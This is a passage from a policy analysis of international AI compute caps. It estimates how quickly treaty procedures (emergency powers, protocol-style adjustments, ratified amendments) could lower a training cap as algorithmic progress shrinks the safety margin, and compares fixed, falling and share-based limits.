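Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge. Inspectors might keep track of the companies' technical staff, but they could not follow everyone who might have a good idea.

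Officials would also have to keep revising which research is banned, and those revisions would go through the same council. A disagreement between its two members could therefore leave both the cap and the research ban out of date.

### Limiting the share of compute spent on capabilities

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. This "capabilities" share would include training stronger models, testing new algorithms, producing training data and running AI systems that help with any of these. Companies could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

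In the authors' example, a company initially spends about two-thirds of its compute on capabilities. The authors roughly estimate that a limit of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by one year. They do not expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

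The plan depends on knowing how companies use their chips. Each company would log its work, classify it as capabilities work or other work, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest publishing every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classified as unrelated to capabilities. They admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, because a company might rent computers elsewhere or mislabel its research. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of the company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities might be using 21 per cent.

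*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every limit on the resources for AI research needs such disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. These disclosures could also help inspectors confirm that developers had obeyed a lower training cap.

As a rough estimate, if cutting research compute tenfold slows algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.5, a cut from 66 to 15 per cent (a factor of 4.4) would slow it by a factor of about 1.8. Progress would fall from 0.78 to 0.43 orders of magnitude a year, and a three-year response would use up 1.3 orders of magnitude of the safety margin instead of 2.3.

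The slowdown would weaken if companies kept buying chips, because the plan limits the share of compute used for research, not the amount. If a company's total compute tripled every year, 15 per cent of it would equal the company's original research compute after about 16 months. For the slowdown to last several years, the parties would have to keep lowering the share or limit total compute as well.

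The one-year estimate of when AI might begin to improve itself rapidly applies to a world where companies could still train larger models. A training cap would already prevent those larger runs, so the two delays partly overlap, and the estimate also does not mean that a cap would last a year longer.

A slowdown in only one country would have a smaller effect on the danger level, although it could slow other countries too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies discovered less, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The article concludes that limiting American companies' resources would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

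### What happens if a slowdown ends suddenly

Progress held back by an agreement might come all at once if the agreement collapses. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes this objection to a proposed deal in which the United States and China would pause software progress from about 2030 but keep building chips. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The article uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 than it would have been in 2030, and about 600 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2040. If it would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

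These figures extend an uncertain estimate far beyond current experience, but the concern also applies to the MIRI draft, which allows monitored factories to keep making AI chips. Scher and colleagues considered having states destroy their chips, so that a country that broke the agreement would need years to rebuild, but decided this was not clearly worth the cost because they believe inspectors can track chips and verify their use. That belief matters most if a dispute over lowering the cap causes one of the two countries to leave, since it would still have its chips after inspections ended.

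## What margin follows from delays of weeks, one year and several years

The margin a cap needs depends heavily on the procedure the parties would use to lower the cap. The records of AI testing, scientific panels and older treaties indicate roughly how long three such procedures would take: an emergency power like the one in the MIRI draft, an adjustment like those under the Montreal Protocol, and an ordinary amendment that each state must ratify.

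### Three response times

| Stage | Emergency power | Adjustment | Ordinary amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 weeks | 4 months | 4 months |
| Assessment | 10 weeks | 6 months | 6 months |
| Decision | Same day | 6 months | 12 months |
| Entry into force | Same day | 8 months | 26 to 96 months |
| Compliance (assumed) | 4 weeks | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total | 19 weeks | 25 months | 49 to 119 months |

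METR must have needed at least five weeks to test the early Claude Mythos model and publish the result. The emergency column assumes that testers start as soon as a new method appears in a declared run. The other two columns assume that testers run a test every three months and that the change comes just after a test. All three assume that the tests can reveal the change. That is plausible for a sudden advance, but testers may need two years to establish that steady progress has sped up.

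For the assessment stage, the ten-week figure is how long the UN panel took to produce its brief on the Hugging Face breach. Using that figure assumes that the evidence is equally clear and that governments have promised to accept the finding. The six-month figure is roughly how long it took to produce the interim version of the first International AI Safety Report, which no government had to approve.

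The next two figures in the middle column come from the 2007 adjustment to the Montreal Protocol. A badly timed proposal would add a year, bringing the total to 37 months. In the last column, the year for a decision comes from the nuclear material convention, the 26 months from the Kigali Amendment and the 96 months from the Doha Amendment. The emergency column assumes that the American and Chinese governments both approve the reduction within thirty days, because it lapses otherwise.

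The time needed for compliance has the least evidence behind it, because no developer has ever had to obey a lowered cap. A month should be enough if inspectors are already on site and only have to stop declared runs, but not if the parties also have to reduce the number of chips people may keep unmonitored. Scher and colleagues give states 120 days from the treaty's start to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit. Taking another 120 days to do this for a smaller limit would use 0.26 orders of magnitude of the margin at 6x a year.

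If the parties circulated a formal proposal while the experts were still working, an adjustment would take 19 months instead of 25. If rivals obeyed an amendment before it was binding on them, the response would take about two years.

An emergency power removes almost all of the legal delay, and testing and assessment then account for nearly four-fifths of the 19 weeks. The Director-General could act in nine weeks by relying on the technical body's own test, without an independent assessment.

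### The margin for each response time

Multiplying each response time by the rate of progress gives the margin in orders of magnitude.

| Response time | 3x a year | 6x a year | 16x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 weeks (emergency power) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 25 months (adjustment) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 3 years | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
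| 49 months (quick amendment) | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 8.9 |
| 119 months (slow amendment) | 4.7 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 17.6 |

The margin depends more on the procedure used to revise the cap than on which estimate of the rate is used. Raising the rate from 3x to 60x a year multiplies the margin by 3.7, while switching from the emergency power to the slowest amendment multiplies it by 27.

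The figures in the table assume steady progress at a known rate. A sudden advance as large as the transformer would add 0.9 to each. That is a small addition for a slow amendment, but it quadruples the margin for an emergency power when progress is 6x a year. Parties with a fast procedure would therefore hold most of their margin to cover sudden advances.

### Which rate to plan for

Barnett gives 3x to 60x a year as the range of published estimates. The upper part of that range describes developers catching up to an existing capability, so it applies in full only if a dangerous model already exists for others to copy. Even then, 60x is probably too high. In the discussion below *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a critic distrusted some of the models behind the estimate. Scher pointed to three capability levels that did not include those models, where the rates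 ran from about 16x to 26x. The critic replied that such rates seemed reasonable, or slightly high, for the fall in compute needed to reach a given benchmark score, but overstated catch-up progress more generally.

All of these numbers rest on little data. Ho and colleagues estimated the fall in compute directly from individual models and got results from 2x to 400x a year. They called this method quite unreliable.

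The rate could also be lower than 3x once a cap is in place, because some past gains depended on growing compute. Epoch AI uses experiments by Gundlach and colleagues to calculate a gain of only 2.23x a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, a size a cap would still allow. At that rate, a three-year response needs a margin of 1.0. But the calculation leaves out better data and most of post-training, so its result is closer to a minimum than a forecast.

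Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* offers some support for this. It describes a literature review and some small experiments by a team at the University of Chicago. The team found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply have scaled them up from small versions. A cap would make such advances harder to find.

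A reasonable approach would be to plan for 6x a year and check that the cap also survives 16x.

### How long a cap of 10^24 FLOP would last

Suppose again, for illustration, that the danger level today is 10^26 FLOP, 100 times a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The margin starts shrinking now, because methods improve while the treaty is being negotiated. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect in one to two years.

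| | 3x a year | 6x a year | 16x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time the margin lasts from today | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| Time left if the treaty takes effect in one year | 3.2 years | 19 months | 8 months | 6 weeks |
| Time left if it takes effect in two years | 2.2 years | 7 months | None | None |

If the treaty took two years to come into force, a 25-month adjustment begun that day would be just in time at 3x a year and too late at any of the faster rates. An emergency reduction would still be in time at 6x. At 16x, the cap would become unsafe four months before the treaty came into force.

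If the danger level falls sixfold each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would remain safe through a two-year wait and a 25-month adjustment only if the danger level today is at least 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Nobody can rule out a level that high, but there is no evidence for it.

Negotiators can change the cap they started with, and Scher and colleagues expect the thresholds to change both during and after negotiations. But after two years of progress at 6x a year, negotiators who wanted the full margin of two orders of magnitude on the day the treaty took effect would have to lower the cap to 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than three times the level below which the draft requires no monitoring, and a government that had agreed to 10^24 might see a treaty with a cap that low as a different treaty.

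### The lowest cap inspectors could enforce

The parties cannot enlarge the margin indefinitely by lowering the cap, because a cap much below 10^22 FLOP would forbid runs that inspectors had little chance of noticing. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft lets people keep unmonitored can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, assuming a fast, low-precision number format and chips working at half their theoretical speed, which the drafters call realistic but optimistic.

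Even the 16-chip limit may be too low to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect enforcement to be challenging, and MIRI concedes that a cluster of that size "probably isn't reliably monitorable". They suggest that the limit might have to fall to eight chips. That would double the time a hidden run takes, adding 0.3 orders of magnitude, which equals less than five months of progress at 6x a year.

If the danger level is 10^26 FLOP today, a cap at 10^22 has a margin of four orders of magnitude, the largest an enforceable cap could have. The last row of the next table therefore shows the longest the parties could safely take to respond.

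| Danger level falls to | Time 16 H100s need for such a run | Years at 3x | Years at 6x | Years at 16x | Years at 60x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 10 weeks | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1 week | 8.4 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

A 25-month adjustment would be in time at all four rates, though with only two months to spare at 60x. A quick amendment would be in time at 3x and 6x. An amendment as slow as Doha's would be too late at all four rates, so no enforceable cap would be low enough for parties who relied on such an amendment.

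Only slower progress can postpone the dates in the last row. A faster procedure would let the parties keep the cap higher until then, but even if they could lower it overnight, after 5.1 years of progress at 6x a year they would have no lower cap left that they could enforce. This matters for the MIRI draft, which proposes a halt that could last decades. Keeping the danger level above 10^22 FLOP for twenty years would require progress to average less than 1.6x a year, which is below every central estimate so far. Over such a period, the ban on research would matter much more than the procedure for revising the cap.

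The real limit may come earlier, because a hidden run can last longer than a week. MIRI thinks a two-year run would be unprecedented and that inspectors might detect it, but a group with 16 H100s would not need to train that long. With training efficiency improving 6x a year, it could wait one year and then reach the same capability with four months of training. The row for 10^23 FLOP, a ten-week run, is probably a better guide than the row for 10^22.

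Falling prices would let more people try. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.5x a year. At that rate, the capacity of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $66,000 in 2030. The draft's restrictions on chip design would slow the fall in prices.

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, are more optimistic. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, they describe a plan to stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones, while older chips gradually go out of use. They think the pause could last a decade or more, depending among other things on how fast training becomes more efficient. In the example here, a decade-long pause would require training efficiency to improve by less than 2.5x a year if the lowest enforceable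 cap stayed at 10^22 FLOP. Their plan might make a lower cap enforceable, since fewer privately held chips could train models. They accept that a small model trained on a single computer may be impossible to detect, and that the pause might fail without a thorough count of existing chips.

### A cap that falls on a schedule

A schedule of automatic reductions would change the calculation. If the cap falls by s orders of magnitude a year and the danger level by g, the margin shrinks only by the difference. Over a response time of T years, the parties need

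m₀ ≥ (g − s) T

Here T is the time it takes to notice that the schedule is too slow and correct it. Suppose the cap falls sixfold each year, progress is 16x a year, and T is three years. The margin must then be (1.20 − 0.78) × 3 = 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.6 for a fixed cap.

| Actual progress | Margin for a fixed cap, 3 years | Cap falling 6x a year | Cap falling 16x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
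| 3x a year | 1.4 | None; cap ends 8 times too strict | None; about 150 times too strict |
| 6x a year | 2.3 | None | None; 19 times too strict |
| 16x a year | 3.6 | 1.3 | None |
| 60x a year | 5.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

A cap that falls sixfold each year helps less than its higher starting level suggests, because it must end as low as a fixed cap. Suppose the danger level is 10^26 FLOP today and progress lowers it 16-fold each year. A fixed cap that has to last three years must start at 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The falling cap could start at 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but it would also reach 2.4 × 10^22 by the end of the third year. Developers could train larger models in the meantime, though the parties would gain no extra time.

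A schedule based on past rates of progress could easily be too strict, because the cap itself may slow progress. If progress fell to 2.23x a year, a cap that fell sixfold each year would be nearly 20 times too low after three years. The schedule could also be too lax if it ignored the gains from running models for longer. A separate limit on the compute used to run models would not work for long because, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, better algorithms would weaken that limit too.

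The cap would fall from 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP to 10^22, the lowest enforceable level, in three and a half years, even if the danger level turned out to be falling slowly. The parties could then stop the reductions, but they would already have forbidden many harmless models.

Suspension of the schedule is the more serious danger. States that rely on a schedule need only a small margin, but that margin is all they have if one of them refuses further reductions. A margin of 1.3 orders of magnitude would last 20 months at 6x a year and 13 months at 16x. Good design gives limited protection against this. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay that proposes building an AI pause around the time needed to respond to a breach, takes the Iran nuclear deal as its precedent and attributes the deal's collapse to political pressures largely unrelated to this design. A compute schedule would be open to the same pressures,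 and parties that doubted each other's commitment to it would need a margin closer to that of a fixed cap.

A limit on capability would not need a schedule for algorithmic progress, because a more efficient method would bring a model to the limit sooner without making the limit obsolete. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would use perplexity and other tests to set common benchmarks, and would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before going further. But developers can test only a model they have already partly trained, so inspectors would still need a compute cap to know which runs to look at.

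### The price of a larger margin

A large margin prohibits people from training some useful models. MIRI says its threshold is meant to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising catastrophic risk, and that setting the threshold too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value.

Nobody has estimated that value, but the cost of the largest legal run gives a sense of scale. If 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars and cost is proportional to compute, the highest safe caps in the example at 6x a year would be as follows.

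| Procedure | Response time | Highest safe cap | Cost of a run at the cap, 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power | 19 weeks | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP | $52 million |
| Adjustment | 25 months | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | $2.4 million |
| Quick amendment | 49 months | 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP | $66,000 |

Of these caps, only the first would have allowed DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

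Existing models and exempt applications would reduce the loss under the MIRI draft, but the loss would still grow over time. According to Bengio and colleagues, the compute used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, and if that continued, developers in 2030 could train with roughly 3,000 times as much as in early 2026. A cap would rule out all of that growth. A cap that fell exactly as fast as methods improved would also keep the best new legal models at the same level of ability. Under a fixed cap, better methods would keep improving those models and shrinking the margin.

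Faster procedures require a permanent technical body and reference models, and they bring false alarms and some loss of national control. But at 6x a year, every month the parties save lets them set the cap 16 per cent higher without giving up any safety. Some months are easy to save. For example, circulating the proposal during the assessment saves six months, so the cap could be 2.4 times as high, and the drawback is little more than some wasted paperwork when the experts find nothing.

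Replacing the 25-month adjustment with a 19-week emergency procedure would allow a cap 22 times as high if progress runs at 6x a year. At 3x the cap could be less than seven times as high, and at 16x more than a hundred times. Governments that expect rapid progress therefore have the strongest reason to accept an official with emergency powers. The case for also leaving out the independent assessment is much weaker. That would shorten the response from 19 weeks to nine, but at 6x the cap could rise by only about 40 per cent. This is too small a gain to justify acting on a single test, because a false alarm could badly damage trust in the technical body.

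Combining a scheduled fall in the cap with reasonably quick correction seems to offer the best trade-off. Suppose the cap falls sixfold each year, the parties can correct the schedule in 25 months, and they want a margin that covers both progress at 16x a year and one advance the size of the transformer. They need 0.9 orders of magnitude for the error in the schedule and 0.9 for the advance, which total 1.7 because both figures are rounded up. A fixed cap with the same correction procedure would need 3.4. If the danger level is 10^26 FLOP, which is a guess, the falling cap could start at 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the fixed one at 4.3 × 10^22. If the danger level were 10^25, both caps would be ten times too high.

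MIRI's 10^24 FLOP cap would be a low enough starting point for such a schedule if the treaty took effect immediately. If ratification took two years, the reductions would have to begin on the day the treaty was signed, and even then the margin would be 0.6 orders of magnitude too small with progress at 16x.
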